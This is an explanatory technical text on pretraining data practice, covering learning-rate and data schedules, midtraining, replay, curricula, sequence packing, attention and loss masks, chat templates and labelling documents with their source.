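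WSD is not the best schedule for every run. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that lowering the learning rate in a straight line to zero consistently beat other schedules in ordinary training. A model with 610 million parameters trained this way on 80 tokens per parameter had a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak. However, the experiments did not save better data for the end, and a schedule that suits an unchanging mixture can waste good text shown late in training.

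*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that tested when to change the data mixture and when to lower the learning rate. In the main experiments, a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10 to 48 percent were mathematics. In all 19 comparisons, the loss on mathematics was lowest when the learning rate was still at its peak as the mathematics was introduced and began to fall well afterwards. For this model, it was best to lower the rate over the last 40 percent of the mathematics period if the new mixture was introduced abruptly, and over the last 20 percent if the share of mathematics rose gradually. The usual advice therefore needs a small correction, which is to introduce the best data before the decay phase begins.

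### Midtraining as a change of mixture

Midtraining applies this idea to whole mixtures, without ranking individual documents. Some developers also use this stage to add documents about how an AI assistant should behave. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, researchers trained models on 128 billion tokens, introduced a specialised mixture partway through, and then fine-tuned each model on one of four tasks. For a one-billion-parameter model, a mixture with 20 percent code lowered the loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.17 to 1.89 nats, and one with 12 percent mathematics lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.94 to 0.85. Mixtures with instructions, general questions and answers, or better web text made almost no difference to any of the four tasks. Midtraining seems to be most useful when the later task looks very different from web text and the new data looks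 like the task.

An alternative is to switch entirely to the target domain, which researchers call continued pretraining. The table compares the two approaches for a model with 160 million parameters, with all losses measured after fine-tuning on Python.

| Data before fine-tuning | Loss on Python | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.31 | 5.25 |
| 20 percent code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards | 2.13 | 5.08 |
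| Code only from 83 billion tokens onwards | 2.22 | 5.37 |

The model that switched to code was trained on about 45 billion tokens of it, nearly twice as many as the model with the mixture, and still did worse on code. It was also worse at predicting ordinary web text than the model trained on no code before fine-tuning. Keeping general text in the mixture protected the model's ability to predict web text and improved its performance on code. In mathematics, midtraining on a mixture also did better than continued pretraining on specialised data alone.

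The comparison changes both the mixture and the starting point. By 83 billion tokens, the cosine schedule had cut the learning rate to roughly a third of its peak, so the model that switched late also learned from its code in smaller steps. The same problem affects the study's timing results. A mixture with 80 percent code was best when it began at 12 billion tokens, but when it began at 105 billion it did substantially worse than a mixture with 10 percent. The researchers suggest that models become less able to adapt as training goes on. But the learning rate had by then fallen below a fifth of its peak, which could produce much the same result. Under either explanation, a larger share of code did not make up for a late start.

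### Replaying general data

Replay means mixing earlier kinds of data into a later stage of training, usually to stop the model from forgetting. Kotha and Liang found that replay also improved their small models' performance on the new task, though most people would expect it to hurt, since less of each batch is about that task. They measured the benefit as data efficiency, where a figure of 2 means that training without replay would need twice as much data for the new task to reach the same loss.

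| Target data | Midtraining in place of fine-tuning | Adding replay to fine-tuning | Adding replay to midtraining | Best two-stage schedule, compared with midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 9.92 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 6.37 | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 2.77 | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

In the fine-tuning runs, pretraining ended with a low learning rate, and a new schedule then began. The midtraining runs used a single WSD schedule for both kinds of data. Using a single schedule helped more than replay did in all three domains. Few people who fine-tune a published model can benefit from this, because developers usually release only the final version. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to release the model as it was before the learning rate fell.

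Replay also helped when Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. Adding general instructions to a small set of web-browsing demonstrations raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percent, and adding general text to 200 million tokens of Basque raised accuracy on Basque questions by 2 percent. If a share ρ of the training steps goes to replay, covering the same target data takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, so using replay for half the steps doubles the length of fine-tuning.

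Part of the gain from replaying web text in the last stage of training can come from the learning rate. If the amount of mathematics is fixed, adding web text means that the mathematics must start earlier, when a falling learning rate is still high. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* shows that replay lowered the loss on mathematics when the rate fell throughout the last 21 billion tokens, but raised the loss when the rate was constant. Replay also brought no benefit when the rate began to fall just as the mathematics was introduced.

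That cannot easily explain the gains in fine-tuning, where the target data had its own learning-rate schedule. Repetition is a plausible second reason why replay helps. Kotha and Liang's models could make several passes over their 4 million target tokens, and too many passes caused overfitting, whereas the 630-million-parameter model never repeated its mathematics data. General text between the repeats may slow memorisation. If so, replay should help most with small target datasets and may help little when there is plenty of fresh target text.

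### Using fine-tuning data during pretraining

The last column of the table includes schedules that move some of the target data into the first stage. Moving the data helped a great deal with instructions, somewhat with mathematics and not at all with code. When three quarters of the target data was in the first stage, replay stopped helping, presumably because the change to the second stage was less sudden.

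A larger experiment tested this with 300 million tokens each of chemistry, symbolic music notation and mathematical proofs. The researchers pretrained billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, either with general text alone or with up to 5 percent from one of these collections. They then fine-tuned every model on the collection until its test loss stopped falling. Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0 percent for music, 1.5 percent for proofs and 0.8 percent for chemistry. Models with early exposure also matched the best general-only result with 1.4 to 1.75 times less pretraining. On proofs, the billion-parameter model with early exposure beat a 3-billion-parameter model that had seen the collection only in fine-tuning.

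At 5 percent, a model makes about 33 passes over the collection before fine-tuning begins. On music, such a model still overfitted less during fine-tuning than one seeing the text for the first time. It started with a lower loss and needed less further training, so it also lost less general knowledge. This agrees with Sedova and colleagues' finding that scarce text tolerates many more passes when it is a small part of a fresh mixture.

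The benefit was smallest for chemistry, which most resembles ordinary web text. The best share of specialised text fell as pretraining became longer, and very small collections worked better when introduced later in pretraining. The method also requires pretraining a model, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning an existing one. The researchers estimate that a billion-parameter model with early exposure requires less total compute than a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model only after it has processed about a trillion tokens in use.

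### Easy-to-hard curricula

Curriculum learning originally meant training on easy examples before hard ones, as schools do. Models already learn in a fairly regular order without it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Neubig, 2026) reports that simple skills appeared in much the same order in models from four families, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. Models usually learned component skills before the tasks that combine them. But this doesn't mean that sorting the documents will speed up learning.

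Sorting the data often helps in short training runs. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) trained more than 200 models with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, using curricula that ordered the data by measures such as readability and lexical diversity. The curricula sped up the early and middle parts of training. Using one only as a warmup could also leave a lasting gain of up to 3.5 percent.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models for 300 billion tokens on the same text, either shuffled or sorted by the age at which people learn its words, by word frequency or by the variety of its verbs. Models with 14 million parameters went through the same sequence of training phases whichever order was used, though the time in each phase differed. In models with up to 160 million parameters, shuffled text eventually led to a rising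 loss and signs that the output layer had run out of capacity. The sorted runs largely avoided these signs. The difference had almost disappeared at 410 million parameters, and a comparison at one billion parameters gave no good evidence that sorting had a lasting advantage.

Sorting the data helped some skills and hurt others. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about 9 points on average, while sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least three" by about 14. These experiments cannot show that difficulty was the cause, because sorting also changed when each source appeared. The word-frequency order, for instance, put much of the code early and much of the web text late. The direction of the sort did matter, though, since reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its advantage.

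Other results also suggest that the benefit of showing easier data first fades as models get more capable. In *Beyond Repetition* (2025), smaller models did better with simple text first, and larger ones did better with simple and complex text interleaved. On the synthetic tasks in *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026), the advantage of a gradual easy-to-hard order fell from 5.5 to 3.3 points as pretraining increased.

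Difficulty is also hard to measure. *ZGCM-1* (2026) sorted general text by the complexity of its vocabulary during a training stage of 0.99 trillion tokens. It left code and mathematics unsorted because a program full of rare words may be simple boilerplate. The schedule improved predictions of code and mathematics but worsened predictions of general text by 0.03 to 0.09 bits per byte. That may suit a model built for mathematics, but not a general assistant.

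*Generative Curriculum Learning* (Maini, 2026) gives the clearest reason not to rely on sorting. One method improved results by 6 percentage points on one corpus and worsened them by the same amount on another. Only uniform sampling, which uses no special order, was robust to the choice of corpus. A possible reason is that nobody wrote these corpora as a course of study, so sorting them by a score can't add the explanations that a later stage needs.

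The paper's alternative is to plan the stages first and then generate text for each. The researchers rewrote mathematics problems at the levels of school grades 1 to 7 and trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on them in grade order. These models scored 3 to 6 points higher on two mathematics tests than models trained on the same rewritten problems in random order. A problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right. Because both groups had the same text, the difference must come from the order. The approach also worked for code. The comparison does not show whether rewriting the problems is worth the effort, and the models are small enough that the effect might still fade in larger ones.

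### Averaging checkpoints so that late data counts

A team can also sort documents from worst to best to make good use of scarce high-quality text, but earlier experiments had found little benefit. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the learning rate, which is lowest when the model reaches the best documents. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, sorted by the DCLM classifier's score. With a constant learning rate, sorting gave a clearly lower loss than shuffling, but most of this advantage disappeared when the rate declined as it normally does.

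A constant learning rate leaves random noise in the parameters. The researchers therefore averaged the parameters of the last six checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Averaging partly cancels this noise while letting the updates stay large.

| Order | Learning rate | Averaged checkpoints | Mean score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | WSD | no | 50.56 |
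| Worst to best | WSD | no | 50.34 |
| Shuffled | constant | yes | 49.94 |
| Worst to best | constant | yes | 50.95 |

Sorting and averaging each did slightly worse than the ordinary method when used alone. Together they did 0.39 points better, which is too small a gain to mean much. In a midtraining experiment where good data was scarcer, the gain was 1.20 points. Combining averaging with a mild decline in the learning rate, to about a third of its peak, raised the gain to about 1.6 points in both settings, though the researchers chose that rate by comparing scores on the same benchmarks.

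Several of the same researchers later used the method in a much longer run. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens for about $6,900 of computing. They sorted documents within each source and moved through all the sources in parallel, which kept the mixture roughly constant and avoided confusing quality with source. They estimated that training on shuffled data would take 2.40 times as much computing to match the result of sorting with averaging, and 1.65 times as much to match sorting alone. Both numbers depend on a curve fitted to shuffled runs of different lengths, so they are less certain than a direct comparison. In repeated runs, the model with sorting and averaging also stayed ahead on GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning.

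Replacing the learning-rate decline with averaging has some independent support. *WSM* reports better benchmark results than WSD when both methods use high-quality data at the end. The span of training covered by the averaged checkpoints mattered more than their number or spacing. Yano (2026) found in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that models trained without a decline performed better after fine-tuning, even though a decline improves the base model's scores. A team that will fine-tune its model should therefore compare schedules after fine-tuning.

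### Choosing an order

Shuffling is a sensible default for most of pretraining. It needs no measure of difficulty, and it keeps the mixture constant, which most small trial runs for choosing weights rely on. The most useful exception is switching to a better mixture late in the run, especially for code, mathematics and other domains unlike web text. The team should keep general text in that mixture and introduce the new data before the learning rate starts to fall.

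Testing alternatives takes fairly little compute with WSD, because the team can save the model shortly before the last stage and run only that stage several times with different data. If the stage takes 10 percent of the training tokens, three versions together use about 30 percent as much compute as a full run.

A team that knows its target domain before pretraining can also spread some of the target text through the whole run. This makes the most sense when the domain is rare on the web and the model will be heavily used. A team that starts from someone else's finished model has fewer options, but it can try several proportions of replay data, including none, and compare the results on both the target task and general tests.

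Sorting by quality makes sense mainly for a team that already has quality scores and is willing to change its learning-rate schedule and average checkpoints. The evidence so far comes from models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer. Easy-to-hard order is most promising for synthetic data, because a team can plan the progression before generating anything. The team still needs a comparison model trained on the same data in random order, since a curriculum that helps on one corpus can hurt just as much on another.

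## Packing documents into sequences and choosing which tokens are trained on

After a team has chosen the order of its documents, it has to fit them into training sequences of equal length, because the hardware works fastest on blocks of one size. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection, was trained on sequences of about 16,000 tokens in pretraining, then 32,000 and finally 512,000 in midtraining. Most web pages are much shorter than a sequence, so teams pack several documents into each one. If they gave each document its own sequence, they would have to fill the remaining space with padding, meaning blank tokens that teach the model nothing, and most of the computation would go into processing it.

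### Three documents in one sequence

Suppose that a sequence holds 4,096 tokens and that the next three documents, A, B and C, have 1,800, 900 and 2,200 tokens. Each ends with a special token that marks the boundary. The simplest method joins all the documents end to end and cuts the result every 4,096 tokens. If each letter stands for about 100 tokens, the outcome looks like this:

```
Sequence 1   AAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAA BBBBBBBBB CCCCCCCCCCCCCC
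Sequence 2   CCCCCCCC DDDDDDDDDDDD ...
```

The last 804 tokens of C land in the second sequence, where the model processes them without the first 1,396.

Within a sequence, information passes between tokens through attention, in which each token scores the earlier tokens and draws most on those with the highest scores. Ordinary attention operates across document boundaries, so a token can draw on earlier documents in the same sequence. A document mask prevents this by adding −∞ to the score of every token in another document, which gives that token a weight of zero.

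| Positions in sequence 1 | Document | Can draw on, without the mask | Can draw on, with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,800 | A | earlier A | earlier A |
| 1,801–2,700 | B | all of A, earlier B | earlier B |
| 2,701–4,096 | C | all of A and B, earlier C | earlier C |

Attention connects about 8.4 million pairs of positions in this sequence without the mask and 3.0 million with it. To save computation, OpenAI trained GPT-3 without the mask, according to *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021). Newer software can skip the blocked pairs, so the mask now saves time.

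*Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a study of models trained on patients' health records, points out that choosing the mask is separate from choosing which documents share a sequence.

### Cutting documents or keeping them whole

If cuts fall every L tokens, a document of d tokens, where d is at most L, has a (d − 1)/L probability of being split. For a 1,000-token document, that is 49 percent with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 24 percent with 4,096 and 6 percent with 16,384.

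*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how splitting a document across sequences can separate words from the context they depend on. A program may define a variable in one sequence and use it in the next. A news summary may mention "Monday morning" when the article that gave the day is in the previous sequence. In both cases, training raises the probability of a word that nothing in the visible text supports, which teaches the model to make things up.

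Their alternative, best-fit packing, cuts only documents that are longer than a sequence. It sorts the documents and pieces from longest to shortest and puts each one into the fullest sequence that still has room for it, or starts a new sequence if none does. With 8-token sequences and documents of 14, 7, 5, 3 and 2 tokens, this splits only the longest document and leaves one token of padding. On a real web corpus, short pages filled the gaps so well that the method needed only 0.0024 percent more sequences than simple cutting. Packing a billion documents took about three hours on one processor thread.

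Ding and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens of code. All the results below are for sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Measure, in percent | Simple cutting | Best-fit packing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (average score) | 46.7 | 48.9 |
| Correct answers when the passage contradicts a known fact | 45.6 | 51.0 |
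| Common sense and general knowledge (average score) | 64.4 | 64.8 |
| Generated programs that use an undefined name, first test set | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Generated programs that use an undefined name, second test set | 9.5 | 4.0 |

The largest gains are on tasks that depend on the text in the model's context. Performance on general knowledge barely changed, probably because common facts appear whole in many other documents. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, the gain on contradictory passages fell from 5.4 to 3.0 points, as expected when fewer documents get split.

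This may be why Beam's developers still used simple cutting in pretraining, with some changes for very long documents. Consecutive pieces of one book can dominate several batches in a row, which shows up as periodic dips in the loss and jumps in the size of the gradient. If the cuts stay fixed, each pass over the book also repeats the same pieces. The developers therefore moved the cuts at random on each pass and scattered the pieces through the run. In smaller trials, this made training steadier and slightly more efficient.

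For midtraining, they switched to a form of best-fit packing because they found that keeping examples whole helped. Their version discards any document longer than the sequence and can leave substantial padding. A team using this method should count the discarded documents, since the longest ones may be those the team most wants for training on long texts.

A simpler measure is to start every sequence with a new document. In the example, the team would discard the last 804 tokens of document C. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used this method in all its experiments because it had improved task scores in early trials. Discarding text matters little when there is plenty of it, but the method is a poor choice for a domain where text is scarce.

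### Blocking attention between documents

Gao and colleagues also tested the document mask on a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens. The mask made training 25 percent faster and raised the average score on ten tasks from 55.0 to 55.7. They trained each version only once, but when they repeated the last tenth of a run with three different sets of data, the averages differed by about 0.1, so the gain is probably real. The gain almost vanished (56.6 against 56.7) when each document began with its web address, possibly because the address helps the model ignore earlier documents.

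The mask also raised the average score of *KORMo* (2025), an open Korean model, from 43.38 to 44.48 percent. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) likewise reports better performance with the mask.

The usual explanation is that unrelated text distracts the model. *SkyLadder* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a second explanation, that the mask gives the model shorter contexts. In its experiments with 8,192-token sequences, fewer than 1 percent of contexts reached that length with the mask on. It also found that models trained with shorter sequences scored better on standard tests, whatever the packing method or mask.

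To use this, they started by limiting attention to blocks of 32 tokens, then lengthened them by one token every eight steps until the blocks reached 8,192 tokens after about 65,000 steps. The table gives average scores on nine standard tests for models with one billion parameters.

| Training text | No document mask | Document mask | Growing blocks, no document mask | Growing blocks and document mask |
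|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 46.3 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| A heavily cleaned web corpus | 52.5 | 54.3 | 55.2 | 54.8 |

With growing blocks, the document mask no longer helped on these tests, so short contexts early in training may account for much of the mask's benefit. Growing blocks also cut training time by 13 percent at this length and by 22 percent with sequences of 32,000 tokens. On tests with long inputs, the mask lowered the average from 15.3 to 13.0 percent for the Common Crawl models but raised it from 11.1 to 12.7 percent for the others.

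### Placing related documents together

If attention crosses document boundaries, a team can try to make the neighbouring documents useful by grouping similar ones. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) compares random packing with a method that uses a search engine to find similar documents. Grouping them lowered perplexity by 0.62 with sequences of about 2,000 tokens and by 0.78 with about 8,000. Taking all the documents in a sequence from one source helped less. But random packing with a document mask gave the lowest perplexity, and Zhu and colleagues found the same. For general pretraining, grouping similar documents therefore seems to be worse than masking, and it also requires searching the whole corpus.

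It may be more useful when a model has to combine facts from several documents. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models on Wikipedia articles, then asked questions that each required two or more articles. The models had to recall the articles from memory before answering. These are the results for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on one set of questions.

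| Articles per sequence | New groups on each pass | Correct answers (%) | Recalled articles with wrong content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 58.6 | 15.5 |
| 2 | yes | 63.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | yes | 64.6 | 13.4 |
| 10 | yes | 57.7 | 47.4 |
| 2 | no | 57.0 | 32.9 |

Always showing two articles together was worse than showing them separately, perhaps because the model learned to recall one only when the other was present. The gain also depended on attention between articles. With that attention blocked, pairs of articles gave 61.2 percent in one setting, compared with 58.6 for single articles, and 60.3 in another, compared with 60.1.

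Training on groups of four improved results but took 2.8 million article readings to converge, compared with 1.6 million for single articles. The groups also came from the benchmark, which lists the relevant articles for each question along with some irrelevant ones. A pretraining team has no such list, so the result provides little evidence of how well groups assembled by a search engine would work.

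Some developers allow attention across documents for other reasons. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes sequences that each contain at least two languages, such as English and Korean, so that the model can learn correspondences between them. But in *Proxy Compression*, skills transferred between different encodings of text even when the model could not attend from one to the other, presumably because the same parameters handled both. Translation may work differently, but a multilingual team should test the mask that blocks attention between documents before removing it.

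The case for grouping documents is strongest when they belong together. In the last stage of midtraining, Beam's developers put the files of a code repository into one sequence, arranged by their dependencies on each other.

### Weighting the loss on each token

Packing determines what the model can read. A team can separately choose which tokens it trains on by giving each token a weight wₜ:

L = Σₜ wₜℓₜ / Σₜ wₜ, where ℓₜ is the loss on the token at position t

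When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary average loss. The model reads a token with weight 0 but is not trained to produce it, and a set of these zeros is called a loss mask. A masked token still affects learning because it is part of the context for later tokens, and the model can learn to use it better when predicting them.

Loss masks are also used in pretraining. Beam's developers set the loss weight to zero for the first token of every document, which the model would otherwise be trained to predict from the end of an unrelated document. Gao and colleagues also masked the source labels they placed before documents.

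How the loss is averaged also affects how much each answer counts. If a team divides the summed loss by the total token weight of the batch, a 1,000-token answer counts a hundred times as much as a 10-token answer. If it averages the loss within each answer first, both answers count equally, but each token of the short one counts a hundred times as much as each token of the long one. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), about a Polish model, describes another adjustment, which multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of trained tokens in the batch to those in a standard batch, so a batch with a quarter as many trained tokens gets half the learning rate.

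### Masking the prompt in fine-tuning

Teams usually mask the prompts in supervised fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reasons: the model's job is to answer questions, not write them, and training on prompts can make it memorise them. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the second reason. In every combination of model and dataset it covers, masking the prompts reduced how many fine-tuning questions an attacker could recover almost word for word, though the attacker could still recover some.

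The effect on performance is less clear. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compares two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the same 30,000 synthetic examples. Masking the prompts lowered the average score from 39.4 to 38.7, and the average without English and French from 31.8 to 29.7. These are small differences from a single comparison. A plausible reason for them is that even the questions are useful text to learn from when the model has rarely seen the language.

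Prompt tokens can also have a weight between 0 and 1 in the loss. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) tested this in *Instruction Fine-Tuning* on data with short answers, where the weight strongly affects how much the answer contributes to the loss. With a 200-token prompt and a 10-token answer, the answer receives 5 percent of the total weight if prompt tokens count fully, 33 percent if they are weighted at 0.1, and 83 percent at 0.01. Weights from 0.01 to 0.5 worked best for multiple-choice questions and short answers, and weights near 1 worked best for long answers. A team with long training answers has less reason to experiment with the weight, since the answers already supply most of the tokens.

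### Training only on useful tokens

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, applied loss masks to ordinary documents. When they trained a small model on mathematical web pages, the loss fell noticeably on only 26 percent of tokens. It was already low on 51 percent, stayed high on 11 percent, and rose on 12 percent.

The method first trains a reference model on a small set of high-quality text. For each token in the main corpus, it then calculates the excess loss, which is the loss of the model being trained minus the loss of the reference model. DoReMi does the same for whole domains. The tokens with the highest excess loss get a weight of 1, and the rest get 0.

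A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on a selected 60 percent of 15 billion tokens averaged 38.1 percent on nine mathematics and science tests, compared with 21.6 percent after ordinary training on the same pages. For a 7-billion-parameter model, selecting 70 percent of the tokens raised the average from 55.8 to 66.2 percent.

Part of this gain probably comes from the reference model's training text, which included synthetic mathematics that the ordinary model never saw. The choice of tokens passes on some information about that text. When Lin and colleagues had no high-quality reference text, the average improvement was at most 3.3 percent. The advantage also shrank to 6.2 and 2.7 points after they fine-tuned all the models on the same worked solutions and tested them on a partly different set of problems. The method doesn't save much computation per token either, since the model still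 has to process the tokens it doesn't train on.

More recently, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead used token weights to keep a model from learning something. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained a classifier to find medical tokens in educational web pages. They masked the loss on those tokens, and in one version also replaced them with a placeholder, because a model that can still read medical words may learn something about them from context.

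In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens raised the loss on medical text to a level that ordinary training would reach with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents raised it only to the level ordinary training would reach with about one-thirtieth. Exam results are a fairer test, because masking the loss on medical words is bound to raise the loss on medical text. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable decline in other subjects. Filtering by token works better because a document about something else can contain a few medical sentences, and filtering by document means either keeping those sentences or losing the rest of the page.

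### Chat templates and role markers

A language model processes a conversation as one stream of tokens. A chat template produces that stream by putting special tokens, called role markers, around each message to show whether it comes from the system (the developer's general instructions), the user or the assistant. After the user's message, the template adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

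*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) gives a complete example. The stream begins with a system message that identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. A user's question about soccer follows, then the assistant marker, then a marker that opens the model's private reasoning. The model learned to write the reasoning marker during training, but in use the developers added it to the prompt so that the model always reasoned before answering.

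Fine-tuning on such streams teaches the model what to write after these particular markers. The markers work like the "Source 1" and "Source 2" labels in the earlier example, so the loss does not determine how far the lesson carries over to text without them. (A system message can also name a trait that the training answers show, which changes what the model learns from them.)

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues measured how much carries over in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026). They trained small assistants on harmless instructions, using reference answers and the output probabilities of a larger model. They trained one version of each assistant with its usual chat template and another on the same text without the markers, then tested both versions with the chat template. The first measure below is the overlap between a model's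 answers and the reference answers, and the second is the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfilled on a test called HarmBench.

| Assistant | Overlap: before training | Trained without markers | Trained with template | Harmful requests: before training | Trained without markers | Trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.8 | 24.8 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
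| Gemma 2 2B | 22.4 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22.5 | 24.0 | 29.0 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Training without markers produced 16 to 53 percent of the improvement in overlap that training with the template did. It also did less damage to the models' refusals. Both results fit the idea that training changes behaviour most in the format used for training. Training in a different format from the one used later is therefore usually wasteful, but a team might choose to do so to protect existing behaviour while adding a narrow skill.

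Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the small model's template matters more than the larger model's, but their figures suggest that the combination matters most. On another safety test, Gemma fulfilled 16.0 percent of harmful requests before training and 51.4 percent after training in which both models used the template. The rate was only 18.3 percent when just the small model used it and 16.9 percent when just the larger one did.

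### Finding formatting mistakes

Training loss rarely reveals these mistakes, because the training program calculates it on the same badly formatted text. A team can find most of them by inspecting the data. Beam's developers built every pretraining sequence in advance and recorded which document each token came from, so a separate program could check the sequences before they committed expensive hardware to training.

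| Mistake | How it shows in the model | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts cut from their context | Programs use names they never define, and summaries add details that are not in the article | Count the documents that would fit in one sequence but span two |
| Leakage between documents | Predictions for a document depend on the unrelated text before it | Change the first document in a sequence: with a correct document mask, the loss on the second stays the same apart from rounding |
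| Wrong loss mask | The model writes the user's next message, or fails to stop | Print a few conversations with the weight of every token |
| Mismatched template | The model does well in the developers' tests and worse in the product | Run one conversation through the training and serving programs and compare the tokens |

Errors in loss masks often arise because training software finds the assistant's replies by searching for the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the software doesn't turn the loss off again at the next user message, the model also learns to write the user's side of the conversation. The marker that ends the assistant's turn needs a weight above zero, or fine-tuning won't teach the model to produce it. A team that masks special tokens therefore has to leave that one unmasked.

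Template mismatches can be as small as a line break. The template in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* has a line break before the reasoning marker, while the template for DeepSeek's closely related models has none. The difference is easy to miss on a screen, but it changes the tokens the model receives.

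## Labelling documents with their source or quality

Role markers show a model who wrote each message in a conversation. Pretraining documents usually have no such labels, because most pipelines keep a page's text and discard its URL, date and quality score. A model trained on both a joke about Apple's Tim Cook and a biography of him has to infer from the wording which is which. A team can restore this information by putting a label in front of every document, which researchers call metadata conditioning.

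### Training with labels, then without

Gao and colleagues train the model in two stages. For the first 90 percent of training, each document begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line. The training loss excludes this label. For the last 10 percent, which they call the cooldown, the documents have no labels, and the learning rate continues along its schedule. Adding the labels takes almost no extra work because most web corpora already record each page's address.

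The cooldown matters because people will mostly use the model without labels. In the earlier ten-document example, labelling every document left the reply to an unlabelled question undetermined. The same problem appears in real models. The table gives scores for models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens and tested without labels.

| Training text | Average of ten tests | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
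|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.7 | 42.7 | 64.8 |
| Labels on everything | 50.3 | 28.8 | 37.2 |
| 90 percent labelled, mixed throughout | 56.4 | 43.1 | 63.7 |
| 90 percent labelled, then 10 percent unlabelled | 56.7 | 44.1 | 63.8 |

About three quarters of the damage from labelling everything was on two of the ten tests. On the other eight, the model did only a little worse, or even better. The repair also takes little training. By the last tenth of this cosine schedule, the learning rate has fallen to about 12 percent of its peak, so small steps are enough to teach the model to work without labels. A cooldown of 20 percent worked equally well (56.8), and 30 percent slightly worse (56.2).

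*Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model, with 196 billion parameters, whose training documents also began with labels, in this case giving their content type, language, domain and source. The loss included the labels for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens. The developers then masked them from the loss, reasoning that the model had learned to use them by then. Gao and colleagues masked theirs from the start because training on the labels had slightly lowered scores in early trials.

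### What the labels saved

The labelled model's average of 56.7 equals that of a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens, so the labels cut the data needed by a third, and the computing from 2,304 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to 1,536. Labels also did better than another round of filtering. When Gao and colleagues instead kept the best 70 percent of a larger pool, as judged by DCLM's classifier, the average was 56.0.

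The saving applies to test scores and not to loss. The labelled model had a perplexity of 13.3 on unseen text, against 13.2 for the standard model and 12.9 for the one with more data, so it was no better at predicting web pages. The improvement was also uneven. OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, supplied 8.5 of the 10 points gained across the ten tests, while three tests got worse. (Longer training showed a milder version of this pattern, with 6.4 of 10.2 points from the same two tests.)

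Labels raised the average in every other setting Gao and colleagues tried, though often by less. The gain was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points each for models with 3 billion and 8 billion. On two less heavily filtered web corpora, the gains were 0.8 and 1.1 points. Each figure comes from a single pair of runs, but such consistent gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

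### Putting a label in front of the prompt

A model trained this way still responds to labels after the cooldown. A developer can use this by putting a web address before the user's question, which Gao and colleagues call conditional inference. They tested it zero-shot, meaning without worked examples, using the addresses of a trivia site and a message board known for offensive posts.

| Label before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
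|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 43.2 |
| www.factmonster.com | 60.9 | 52.4 | 45.7 |
| boards.4chan.org | 53.6 | 47.8 | 41.1 |

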